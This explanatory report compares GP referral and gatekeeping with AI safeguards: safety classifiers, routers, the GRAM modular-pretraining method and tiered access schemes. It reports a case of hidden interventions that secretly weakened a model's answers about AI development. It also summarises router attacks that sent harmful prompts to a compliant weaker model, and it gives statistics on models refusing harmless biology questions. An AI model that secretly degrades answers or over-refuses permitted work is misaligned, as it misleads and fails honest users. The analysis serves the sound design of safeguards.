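Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule difficult. Some have confidentiality duties that restrict who may see their information, and letting another company store it can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Anthropic worked on a revision with more than 100 customers and announced it in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of activity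 for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

This arrangement suits a bank that wants to know whether a criminal has stolen an employee's login. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the flag then goes to the people it is about. Attacks that use several companies' accounts may also be harder to connect if each company holds its own records.

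The new system was due to arrive in stages from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers can again use Fable, including version 5.2, with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The classifiers still check their requests as they arrive, but Anthropic cannot search stored conversations for patterns. It has temporarily accepted this gap, which the 30-day rule was supposed to close.

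Even 30 days is short compared with a medical record, which may cover a patient's whole life. An attacker willing to work slowly can wait for earlier requests to disappear. Keeping records longer would make this harder, but it would also leave more private material for a thief or a court to obtain, nearly all of it from people who had done nothing wrong.

### A cheap test before referral

Williamson, Porteous and colleagues (2026), in *Scottish Referral Guidelines for Suspected Cancer (2025)*, note that GPs have few tests to help them assess possible cancer and that most symptoms predict it weakly. Bowel cancer is an exception, because GPs can use the faecal immunochemical test (FIT). Bowel tumours often bleed in amounts too small to see, and the FIT measures the blood in a faeces sample that the patient collects at home. For most symptoms of possible bowel cancer, NICE recommends a FIT first,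 then urgent referral if the result is at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces. A patient with a lump in the rectum does not need the test before referral.

Suppose 1,000 patients have symptoms that carry a 3% risk of bowel cancer, and a test is positive in 90% of those with cancer and 15% of those without it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 27 | 146 | 173 |
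| Negative test | 3 | 824 | 827 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A GP following the 3% rule without the test would refer all 1,000, and most would need a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. With the test, the GP refers 173, and the conversion rate rises from 3% to about 16%. The test delays three diagnoses but spares 824 people a needless referral, or about 275 for each delayed diagnosis. NICE's threshold equates one missed cancer with 32 needless referrals, so by that standard the test is well worth using.

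The test also helps with patients whose symptoms carry too low a risk for referral. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 6 (0.90 divided by 0.15), and a negative one multiplies them by about 0.12 (0.10 divided by 0.85). A positive result therefore raises a 1% risk to nearly 6%, which is high enough to justify referral.

On these figures, the test result can change the GP's decision for anyone whose risk before the test is between about 0.5% and 21%. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the risk under 3%, and above it, even a negative result leaves the risk over 3%. The limits of the range are the two testing thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer described, if the test costs almost nothing.

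Patients who test negative still need safety-netting, because three of them have cancer. Their risk as a group is only about 0.4%, but a patient's risk rises again if symptoms continue. *What would primary care practitioners do differently after a delayed cancer diagnosis?* advises doctors to stay uneasy when tests are negative but the patient isn't improving, even if a specialist thinks cancer is unlikely.

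### A cheap screen and a stronger classifier

A developer can arrange two classifiers in the same way. A small, fast one checks every request, and a larger, slower one checks only those the first flags. The service blocks a request only if both flag it.

The invented classifier from the earlier examples checked 10 million requests and flagged 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones, along with 99,990 harmless ones. Suppose a stronger classifier checks the flagged requests, and it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.

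| | Harmful | Harmless | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the cheap screen | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Flagged by both | about 940 | about 2,000 | 32% |

The second check removes 98% of the false positives. If it costs 100 times as much to run as the first, using both in sequence costs about 2% as much as running the second on everything.

However, the service now misses about 60 harmful requests instead of ten, because an attacker has to fool only one of the two classifiers. The developer can recover most of these by lowering the second classifier's threshold. If its scores follow the bell curves described earlier, raising its hit rate to 99% would raise its false-alarm rate to about 8.5%. The service would then miss about 20 harmful requests and wrongly block about 8,500 harmless ones, and its conversion rate would still be ten times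 that of the first classifier alone.

These calculations assume that the stronger classifier wrongly confirms only 2% of the harmless requests that the first one flagged. These requests are the hardest to recognise as harmless, so a developer cannot estimate this error rate from ordinary traffic.

A FIT also gives the GP new evidence by measuring blood in the stool, which the GP could not know about from the patient's story. A stronger classifier may interpret the same text more accurately, but it has no new evidence unless the developer gives it information the first check did not use, such as the account's earlier requests.

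### Asking a specialist for advice

GPs in England can also write to a specialist without referring the patient, through a service called Advice and Guidance. They might ask how to treat someone, what a test result means or whether a referral would help. NHS England's *Advice and Guidance* (2025) distinguishes advice before a referral from advice after one, when the specialist reads the referral and may return it with guidance. Asking for advice before a referral does not start the NHS waiting-time clock.

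The government hoped this would shorten waiting lists. In April 2025, it began paying practices £20 for each request made before a referral. It hoped for 4 million requests in 2025/26, 2 million of which would divert a patient from hospital care. In the first nine months, GPs made about 2.6 million requests and specialists diverted 1.1 million of them, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

*Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care* (Rolewicz, Bagri and Scobie, 2026) found no sign that the payment had sped up the growth of Advice and Guidance. Diversions between April and November 2025 were 18% higher than in the same months of 2024, but they had already risen by 13% the year before. If the payment caused the whole difference between 13% and 18%, it produced roughly 45,000 extra diversions. It had cost about £43.5 million by then, or nearly £1,000 per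 extra diversion.

The number of diversions may also exaggerate the effect on hospitals. Pulse's *GP advice and guidance requests up nearly a quarter since payment introduced* explains that a request counts as diverted when the specialist returns it with advice expected to have prevented a referral. But some GPs only wanted an opinion and would not have referred the patient. Referrals rose by 3% over the same period, although they might have risen faster without the service.

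The £20 payment has ended, and the money is now part of practices' general funding. Under the 2026/27 contract, GPs must use Advice and Guidance before or instead of a planned referral where clinically appropriate. They must also follow local referral routes, including "single points of access", which handle requests for advice and referrals together. *General Practitioners* (Kinnock, 2026) is a health minister's answer to an MP's question about an aim to send 25% of GP referrals in ten busy specialties back to GPs by 2027.

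Critics accuse the government of using the service to ration referrals. The Department of Health and Social Care's *How advice and guidance is helping to cut waiting times for patients* (2026) denies this and says that GPs still make the decision and that any patient who needs a referral will get one. But a target for diversions makes that harder to guarantee, because a health service can meet the target by turning away people who needed to be seen.

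Specialists also need time to reply. In February 2026, GPs made 305,000 requests for advice before a referral, 26% more than a year earlier. Counting every kind of specialist advice, the total was 1.1 million, the Royal College of Physicians reported in *Senior doctors could face rising demand under planned care advice reforms* (2026). If each of the 305,000 requests took ten minutes to answer, specialists would need about 51,000 hours that month. The college wants hospitals to set aside time for this work in senior doctors' schedules.

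GPs use Advice and Guidance when they expect a quick and useful answer, but worry about taking on work that belongs to hospitals, according to a study discussed in *Making Advice and Guidance work in general practice* (BJGP Life, 2026). Rolewicz and colleagues found no systematic evaluation of the policy. In August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, responded to concerns about the service's safety with an interim report, *Electronic patient record systems* (2026). It recommended a rapid evaluation to protect patients (Healthcare Today, *Reevaluation of NHS advice and guidance services needed*, 2026). England had made the service a normal step before referral without knowing how often a diverted patient later turned out to need a specialist.

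### Asking the user a question

A GP asks another doctor for advice because that doctor knows something the GP does not. When an AI model cannot determine what a request is for, the user usually knows, so the easiest way to find out is to ask them.

Asking users whether they have good intentions achieves little. Suppose every honest user gives a reassuring answer, and so do 80% of those planning misuse. A reassuring answer then reduces the odds of misuse by only a fifth. A specialist can rely on a GP's account because the GP is trained and accountable, whereas an anonymous user can invent a job, an employer and a deadline.

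It is better for the model to ask what kind of help would be enough. If someone asks how a poison affects the body, the model could ask whether anyone has swallowed it. If so, it can explain what to do and whom to call, which is of little use to a poisoner. Someone who asks how attackers exploit a software flaw may only need to know which update fixes it. The model does not have to believe the user in either case, because these answers are safe even if the user is lying.

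Questions also take users' time. If a model asked one whenever the cheap screen in the example flagged a request, it would question about 100 honest people for every person planning harm. Questioning them is still less of a burden than blocking them, if the question is short and a reasonable answer gets them the help they wanted.

### Letters, forms and feedback

If the GP decides to refer, the specialist first learns about the patient from the GP's letter. A good letter explains what the GP is worried about, what they have already tried and what they want the specialist to do. The specialist may decide from the letter alone that the GP can manage the problem, and return the referral with advice. If the letter leaves out an important symptom, that decision may be wrong, and the GP has to notice that the patient is waiting for an appointment that won't happen.

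Akbari and colleagues (2008) reviewed 17 studies of ways to improve referrals, 12 of them in the UK, for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. SUPPORT Summaries (2016) condenses their findings. Sending GPs a guideline made little or no difference to how many patients they referred. Adding a structured form, with a checklist for GPs to complete when referring, did not change the number much either.

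The forms did improve the steps before and after referral. GPs carried out more of the right tests for couples with fertility problems. A study of urological conditions combined guidelines and forms with meetings and direct access to tests, and waiting times for a first appointment fell by about 30%. The odds that the specialist could decide on treatment after one appointment were nearly six times as high, but the patients were no healthier a year later.

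Clarke, Blundell and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Can guidelines improve referral to elective surgical specialties for adults?* (2010), which reviewed 24 studies of non-urgent referrals to surgeons. All the controlled studies that looked at tests before referral found an improvement. In one fertility trial, GPs with a guideline and a form assessed a hormone test correctly for 72% of patients, compared with 41% for other GPs. The effect on referral numbers was inconsistent, and the two studies that measured patients' health found no difference. Guidelines written locally seemed to work better than national ones, although most of the studies had no control group.

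Teaching by specialists had larger effects. In the studies that Akbari and colleagues reviewed, it increased referrals for indigestion by 54% and reduced orthopaedic referrals by 48%. Another study found no change. When GPs and orthopaedic surgeons saw patients together, 35.7% were free of their disorder after a year, compared with 23.7% of other patients. Each of these results comes from a single study. A health service that judged the teaching by whether referrals fell would have called the indigestion programme a failure, even though it probably made referrals for tests more appropriate.

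Evidence on second opinions and financial incentives is weaker. In one study, colleagues in the same practice considered 30% of referrals unnecessary. The four studies of financial incentives provided very low-certainty evidence. None of the 17 studies lasted longer than two years, and few measured patients' health.

The context passed on with a request is an AI service's equivalent of a referral letter. Fable's fallback already passes the request on within the same conversation, so the user does not have to repeat everything. A structured note could add why the classifier flagged the request, what the user wants to achieve and which of the user's claims the service has checked. Without a record of those checks, the next system might treat "I work for a hospital" as fact because another model had written it down.

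The medical trials suggest that such a form would do more to help the next system handle a request than to reduce the number of requests passed on. Their results for guidelines are harder to apply, because a busy GP may never open a new guideline, whereas a developer can train a classifier on one and test whether the classifier follows it. Feedback from experts seems worth copying, but the developer should check whether it makes decisions more accurate, not just whether it reduces the number of flags.

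### Telling users about a block

A patient normally knows whether a GP has referred them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, users could see fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, but had no way of knowing when the service had restricted its answers about developing advanced AI models. Fable still answered these requests, but hidden interventions made the answers less effective. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

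Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document, where AI researchers found it and objected. The company reversed the policy the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes its promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

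*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's explanation. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find out what gets past it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sends 300 variations of a prompt needs to know which one worked, and a hidden safeguard leaves them unsure.

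Secretly weakening answers also misleads honest users. A researcher who receives a weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work or abandon a good idea. Similarly, if a GP who suspected a patient of misusing painkillers secretly prescribed a weaker tablet in the usual box, the patient would not know to look for another doctor. When blocking is hidden, the developer also loses complaints from people it has blocked by mistake, which are one of the few ways to discover false positives.

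Making the safeguard visible does not seem to have ruined its accuracy. By September, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed advanced AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the move to a visible safeguard but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

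A reason for a refusal is useful if people can act on it. Someone who learns that a cybersecurity classifier blocked their request can reword it or apply for verification. A more detailed reason, such as the exact phrase that triggered the classifier, would help an honest user more, but it would also show an attacker what to change. A developer can reasonably name the category and withhold the details.

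Fable's users can report a mistaken block, and Anthropic uses the reports to improve its classifiers, but it does not promise to reconsider the blocked request. By contrast, Martha's Rule lets patients in English hospitals and their families ask for an urgent review if they think staff are not dealing adequately with a worsening condition. An AI company could not have a person review every block, but it could offer this to users who have verified their identity and whose work a classifier keeps interrupting.

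A mistaken block can also cost the user money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has begun to answer. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories. The charge makes it expensive to send hundreds of variations of a prompt, but a biologist also pays it when a classifier blocks a harmless question.

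## Building a referral from a general model to a restricted one

Most AI services either block a suspicious request or send it to a weaker model. To send it to a stronger one, as a GP refers a patient to a specialist, a developer needs a rule for when the general model should hand over a request and a restricted system that can do something the general model cannot. Researchers have worked on handover rules for more than fifty years, but on restricted systems of this kind for only a few.

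### When to hand over a decision

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that sorts things into categories should decline to answer and leave the case to someone else. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none and declining carries a penalty of *c*. If the machine's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − *q*. The machine should therefore answer only when 1 − *q* is less than *c*, which means *q* must be above 1 − *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the machine has to be more than 80% sure. It gives the same answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

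When there are only two possible answers, Chow's rule produces two thresholds, much like Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for medical tests. For an AI service, the two answers are "harmless" and "harmful". Suppose that answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, that escalating any request is a fifth as bad as refusing a harmless one, and that the restricted tier always makes the right decision. If *p* is the probability of misuse, the expected losses are as follows.

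| Decision | Average cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 100 × *p* | below 0.2% |
| Escalate | 0.2 | between 0.2% and 80% |
| Refuse | 1 − *p* | above 80% |

Without a restricted tier, the threshold formula gives a single cutoff at about 1%. The service would refuse a request with a 5% chance of being harmful, although 19 out of 20 users who send such requests are honest. Escalation gives these requests a second review. It also sends requests with a risk between 0.2% and 1% for review, which the service would otherwise have answered.

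Some companies already escalate uncertain cases to people. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Authorised Microsoft employees review flagged content when the automatic classifier is not confident enough to decide.

Chow's rule assumes that whoever takes over the case will get it right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats the rule as a special case of learning to defer, in which a developer trains a model to predict when another decision-maker would do better. The model should hand over a case only if the other decision-maker's expected error, plus a penalty for handing over, is smaller than its own.

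For example, suppose a model is 70% sure about each of two requests, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and handing a request over has a penalty of 0.1. The expected penalty for keeping either request is 0.30. The specialist is right 95% of the time about requests like the first, so the expected penalty for handing it over is 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.15, and the model should hand it over. The specialist is right only 72% of the time about requests like the second, so the expected penalty for handing it over is 0.38, and the model should keep it, although Chow's rule would hand over both.

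For some requests, the specialist may have only the same few lines of text that the general model saw. To learn to recognize these requests, the general model needs training examples that show its own answer, the specialist's answer and the correct one. Developers can get these examples for programming questions, where they can run the code. Such examples are much harder to get for misuse, which developers may never discover.

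### Cascades and routers

Developers have mostly used deferral to save money. In a model cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and a larger one takes over if the answer looks poor. FrugalGPT was an early example. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) applies Chow's rule to each word fragment, so the small model hands the next fragment to the larger one when its confidence in its best choice is too low.

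A router chooses a model before any model has answered. RouteLLM, an influential early router, learned from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and from another 120,000 that its developers generated with AI. It uses these comparisons to estimate the probability that the stronger of two models would give the better answer. Early studies found that such routers could halve calls to GPT-4 on a standard set of questions.

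Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three versions of RouteLLM and two commercial routers from Amazon on questions that the weaker model could answer just as well, and on 50 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of each set that went to the stronger model.

| Router | Simple arithmetic | Easy programming problems | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 4% |
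| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 64% | 7% | 10% |
| Random choice | 50% | 51% | 50% |

The RouteLLM routers seem to have learned to treat mathematics and programming as hard, so they sent even trivial sums to the stronger model. Two of them sent nearly all the harmful prompts to the weaker model, Mistral 7B. It complied with every harmful prompt, whereas GPT-4o refused all of them unless the researchers disguised them with persuasive arguments. Fable's fallback deliberately sends such prompts to a weaker model, but one with its own safeguards. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o are now old, but a developer choosing a fallback model still has to check how well it refuses harmful prompts as well as test its knowledge.

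### Difficulty and risk

A request is difficult if a weaker model would probably get it wrong, and risky if a good answer could do harm. A geometry proof can be difficult but safe, while a convincing phishing email is easy to write but risky. A router trained only on the quality of answers isn't trained to distinguish difficulty from risk.

In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 openly available models did on ordinary questions and on security tests, in which a good answer refuses a harmful request or resists a malicious instruction. They used about 39,000 requests in total. The model that did best on the security tests, Foundation-Sec-8B, came ninth on the ordinary questions. Longer answers did not improve security. One programming model's score on ordinary questions rose from 10% to 79% as the researchers let it write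 more, but it was safest with a limit of 120 tokens, probably because refusals are short.

They then scored routers on a scale where 0 means no better than choosing at random and 100 means always choosing the best option. They tested the routers on new requests from the same sources as the training data and on requests from nine unfamiliar sources.

| Router | Ordinary, familiar | Security, familiar | Ordinary, unfamiliar | Security, unfamiliar |
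|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| SCRouter | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |

R2-Router was the best existing router on familiar requests, but on unfamiliar security tests it did about as well as random choice, and several others did worse.

SCRouter is the researchers' own design. A small classifier first estimates *w*, the probability that a request is a security test. Two separate predictors then estimate how useful and how safe each model's answer would be, and the router combines them:

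quality = (1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × safety.

The router chooses the model with the best balance of quality and cost. Merging its two predictors into one lowered its overall score on familiar requests from 60.9 to 49.9.

The small classifier is the weak point. It recognised 99.6% of familiar security tests. On unfamiliar prompts, it recognised only 74.2% of security tests and misclassified about 13% of ordinary questions as tests, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. SCRouter also treats refusal as the right response to any harmful request, so it looks for the model that refuses most reliably. It cannot identify a user, such as a hospital researcher, who should get a fuller answer.

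*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that routers designed for safety also have trouble with unfamiliar requests. The study used the results of 44 models on 393 harmful requests, and tested a router on whole categories of request excluded from its training. When the router could choose between two models, it produced harmful answers to 22.3% of requests on average, compared with 23.0% when using whichever model had been safer in training. In 91% of the pairs, the router sent every new request to that same model. Routing helped more with all 44 models to choose from, reducing the rate of harmful answers from 11.3% to 8.2%.

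Some published evaluations make routers look worse than this because the researchers compare them with the best single model, chosen after seeing the test results. No developer could do that in practice. The model that caused the least harm also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model, which a count of harmful answers does not show.

These results suggest that a developer should test a router on kinds of request it has not handled before, and compare it with a single model chosen before the test.

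### A restricted tier that knows more

Even a perfect router needs somewhere to send a request. *Structured access* (2022), an early account of controlled access to AI, distinguishes controls inside the system from controls in the procedure for using it. To keep people from using a model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for that purpose.

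Because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has access to the full model. If the general model lacked the dangerous knowledge, they would find much less.

The surest way to achieve this is data filtering, which means removing sensitive material before training. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that sensitive biology also helps people develop vaccines, so filtering it out makes the model less useful to everyone. A developer could train one model with the material and another without it, but would need another model for each extra combination of subjects. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) considers this impractical because a company might need dozens of models. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, is cheaper, but further training on a small amount of data can bring the knowledge back.

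Wybitul suggested putting sensitive knowledge into separate modules of a single model. An attacker who tried to avoid detection by keeping a module switched off would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. The idea was only theoretical in 2025, but researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have since tested a method of this kind.

### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core block in every layer and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the blocks in a layer is

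core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …,

where *x* is the signal entering the layer and each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. The core and the virology module both process batches about virology. The module always learns from them, but in the main experiment the core learned from only about half. The core always learns from batches of general text. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

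After training, the developer sets the switches for each customer. With every module off, the customer has the general model. Setting the virology switch to 1 adds only virology. No part of the model determines the settings, so the developer can tie them directly to a record of who has permission.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text came to 16 billion tokens, and the text on each sensitive subject came to about 40 million. The researchers compared five versions of the model, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each.

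| Method | Cost of training all five versions | What the developer has to run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Five times a normal run | Five models | The standard for comparison |
| GRAM | One normal run | One model with modules | Close to filtering |
| Branching, with small add-ons | One normal run | One model with add-ons | Close to filtering |
| Branching, with full copies | One normal run | Separate models | Close to filtering |
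| Unlearning | One normal run | Five models | Further training restored most of the knowledge |

Branching means training a base model on general text only, then teaching each sensitive subject to a separate copy or a small add-on (a LoRA adapter). Branching did about as well as GRAM when a customer needed one subject. Switching on all four add-ons together lowered performance, whereas GRAM's modules worked as well together as they did alone. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a hospital could have virology and cybersecurity without the developer training anything new.

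GRAM also worked better than filtering or add-ons when labels were missing. A developer cannot label every page of training text correctly, so the researchers tested the methods with half the labels removed. On a switched-off subject, GRAM performed as well as a normal model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and add-ons. A lower figure means better removal. GRAM probably did better because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

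The 60% figure is high partly because predicting a virology paper includes predicting ordinary English, which the core does well. The gap between subjects that were switched on and those switched off widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though even the largest is tiny compared with a commercial model. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do anything dangerous. They also did not test the effect of then training the model to follow instructions, which might blur the separation.

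Some subjects may be too closely connected to separate. Removing a subject could also make referral harder. A GP can refer a patient to a cardiologist because the GP knows enough cardiology to recognise a possible heart problem. A general model without knowledge of virology would be safer to release but might not recognise a dangerous virology question. The developer would need a safety classifier that has that knowledge but can use it only to sort requests.

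### Three policies for access

Differential access is one way to decide who should get which AI capabilities. In cybersecurity, it means releasing them in a way that favours defenders over attackers. Under the most open approach, "Promote Access", developers encourage defenders to use low-risk tools. Under "Manage Access", they offer riskier tools to users they have checked and continue to monitor. Under "Deny by Default", they restrict the most dangerous tools to a handful of organisations.

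The choice depends on how dangerous the capability is, how securely an organisation could use it and how much other people rely on that organisation. A small clinic badly needs protection but may have nobody who can keep a powerful hacking tool safe, so a security company could use the tool on the clinic's behalf. Differential access therefore goes further than existing verification programmes, which wait for customers to apply.

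In biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort topics instead of users. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts and divided them into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a very small body of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers should remove it from training data and refuse it to everyone, apart from vetted people who test the safeguards.
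- **Biomedical dual-use research of concern** (149 prompts) should be available to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) should be open to all. It includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, to show where the boundary lies.

Only the middle set needs referral. A GP can refer any patient to a specialist, but under this scheme some requests cannot be referred to a restricted model, however good the user's credentials.

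Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models as an ordinary member of the public would use them, so a model had to refuse the first two sets and answer the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, the highest rate, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. But Claude answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions Claude refused were mainly close to the boundary. When the researchers repeated the test on four models a few weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15, although the models' names had not changed.

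The test did not include any verified scientists, so it does not show whether a model can give the right people access to the middle set. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard. Users may share credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and an identity check does not reveal someone's intentions.

MAIAM, a proposal by Toh and Jain, sorts whole AI systems into three tiers. They want regulators or an independent standards body to assign the tiers, because nobody verifies the result when developers grade their own products. Within a tier, a system with proven safeguards would get the broadest access the tier allows, and one with unproven safeguards the narrowest. The proposal also includes a capability ceiling, above which nobody should build or use a system. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the top tier concentrates power.

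| Policy | What it sorts | Who can use the restricted part | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access | Cyber capabilities and defenders | Defenders who are secure and important to others | The most dangerous tools, to nearly everyone |
| BioTIER | Topics in biology | Verified scientists with institutional oversight | Topics that could contribute to a catastrophe |
| MAIAM | Whole AI systems | Vetted organisations | Systems above the capability ceiling |

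A referral system could use all three at different points. MAIAM's tiers would determine which models the public can use, BioTIER's sets would determine which questions to escalate, and the criteria for defenders would help decide which organisations to approve first.

### One question from a hospital laboratory

Suppose a researcher in a hospital laboratory asks a general model how the human immune system recognises a particular virus. Wybitul uses a similar question as an example of a dual-use request. The system below is invented, but most of its parts come from the designs described above.

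| Stage | Information available | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model and safety classifier | The question and the earlier conversation | Answer the textbook part and escalate the rest | The topic, the risk score and the user's unchecked claim to work at a hospital |
| Access check | The account, the topic and the user's credentials, but not the question | Whether this person may use the restricted tier for this topic | Which credentials it checked, when, and when they expire |
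| Restricted model and second classifier | The question, a note from the general tier and the result of the access check | Answer, refuse or ask a person | The question, the answer and which module was on |
| Human reviewer, if needed | All of the above and the user's description of the project | Approve or refuse | The reviewer's name and reasons |

The first classifier estimates from the text a 1% chance that the question is an attempt at misuse. Given the harms assumed earlier, that is too high for the service to answer and far too low for it to refuse, so it escalates the question. In the meantime, the general model explains how immunity works, which any textbook covers.

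The access check shows that the hospital has confirmed the researcher's job and that she has a current biosafety certificate. If these credentials are 50 times as common among honest people who ask such questions as among those planning misuse, the odds of misuse fall from 1:99 to 1:4,950, a probability of about 0.02%.

The restricted model's answer is more useful, so it would also do more damage if misused. If it would do five times as much, the limit for answering without human review falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, and the researcher is still below it. The second classifier confirms that the question is not one the service refuses to answer for anyone, and the restricted model answers with its virology module on.

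A colleague with only a university email address might get a different result. If such addresses are only five times as common among honest users as among dishonest ones, the risk is about 0.2%, and the question goes to a reviewer, who could telephone the university. A user with no credentials would get the textbook explanation and learn which check would give them more access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers decide in advance which uses justify access to a dual-use model and how to establish that a user is trustworthy, so reviewers would not have to invent a policy for each case.

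When the researcher has her answer, the service switches the module off and returns her to the general model, which receives a short note of what happened, much as a GP receives a specialist's letter. If her next question is about the laboratory's holiday rota, she needs no special access. If she asks about the virus again, the service can rely on the same credentials until they expire, but it still classifies each new question. It refuses follow-up questions on topics that are closed to everyone, whatever credentials she has.

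Such a system would inconvenience few people. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, or 85,000 out of 10 million. Software could check nearly all of these. If one in 100 needed a human reviewer for ten minutes, the reviews would take about 142 hours. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. A biosafety certificate takes much longer to get, and some countries do not issue one, so Wybitul suggests that staff approve applications from researchers there by hand.

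The records are themselves a risk because they connect named people to questions about dangerous viruses. A thief or a hostile government could use them to find out who is working on what. The developer can reduce this risk by storing identities separately from questions and letting reviewers connect the two only when they have a case to decide.

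## What gatekeeping does to health, spending and fairness

Even if GPs refer accurately and specialists reply promptly, patients might still be better off without gatekeeping. Researchers test this by comparing patients who need a GP's permission to see a specialist with patients who can go directly. The clearest finding is that gatekeeping reduces visits to specialists. Its effects on spending and health are much less certain.

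### Two reviews of the evidence

*Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems* summarises a 2011 review by Velasco Garrido and colleagues of 26 studies. Most of the studies linked gatekeeping with lower use of health services and lower spending. But estimates of the savings ranged from 6% to 80%, which is too wide a range to predict what any one country would save. The effect on patients' health was unclear.

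Sripa, Hayhoe and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care, and health outcomes, use*, extended the search to September 2017. They screened 4,899 records and kept 25 studies, including the 2011 review. Seventeen came from the US and eight from Europe, and only one was a randomised trial. The team could not average the results because the studies measured such different things.

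Some of the results on quality favour gatekeeping. Women in American health plans with gatekeepers had more breast and cervical screening. Among patients with chest pain, 33% of those with a gatekeeper had a cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart, compared with 19% of those without. Sripa and colleagues list this under quality of care, but the procedure is invasive, so a higher rate is better only if the extra patients needed it.

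In other studies, gatekeepers' diagnoses were often wrong. Doctors who referred patients to American hand surgeons were right in 31% of cases, and GPs who referred patients to emergency surgeons in the Grampian region of Scotland were right in 43.6%. These figures may understate the quality of the referrals, because a GP who suspects appendicitis and sends the patient to hospital has made a good referral even if the surgeon finds a different emergency. A general AI model could likewise be right to escalate a request without knowing exactly what the user is planning.

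In the randomised trial, patients with a gatekeeper reduced their specialist visits by 0.57 a year more than patients with direct access, and their hospital stays by 0.14, or about one stay a year for every seven patients. However, Sripa and colleagues rated the experimental studies at high risk of selective reporting, meaning researchers may have published only some of their results.

The evidence on spending points in both directions.

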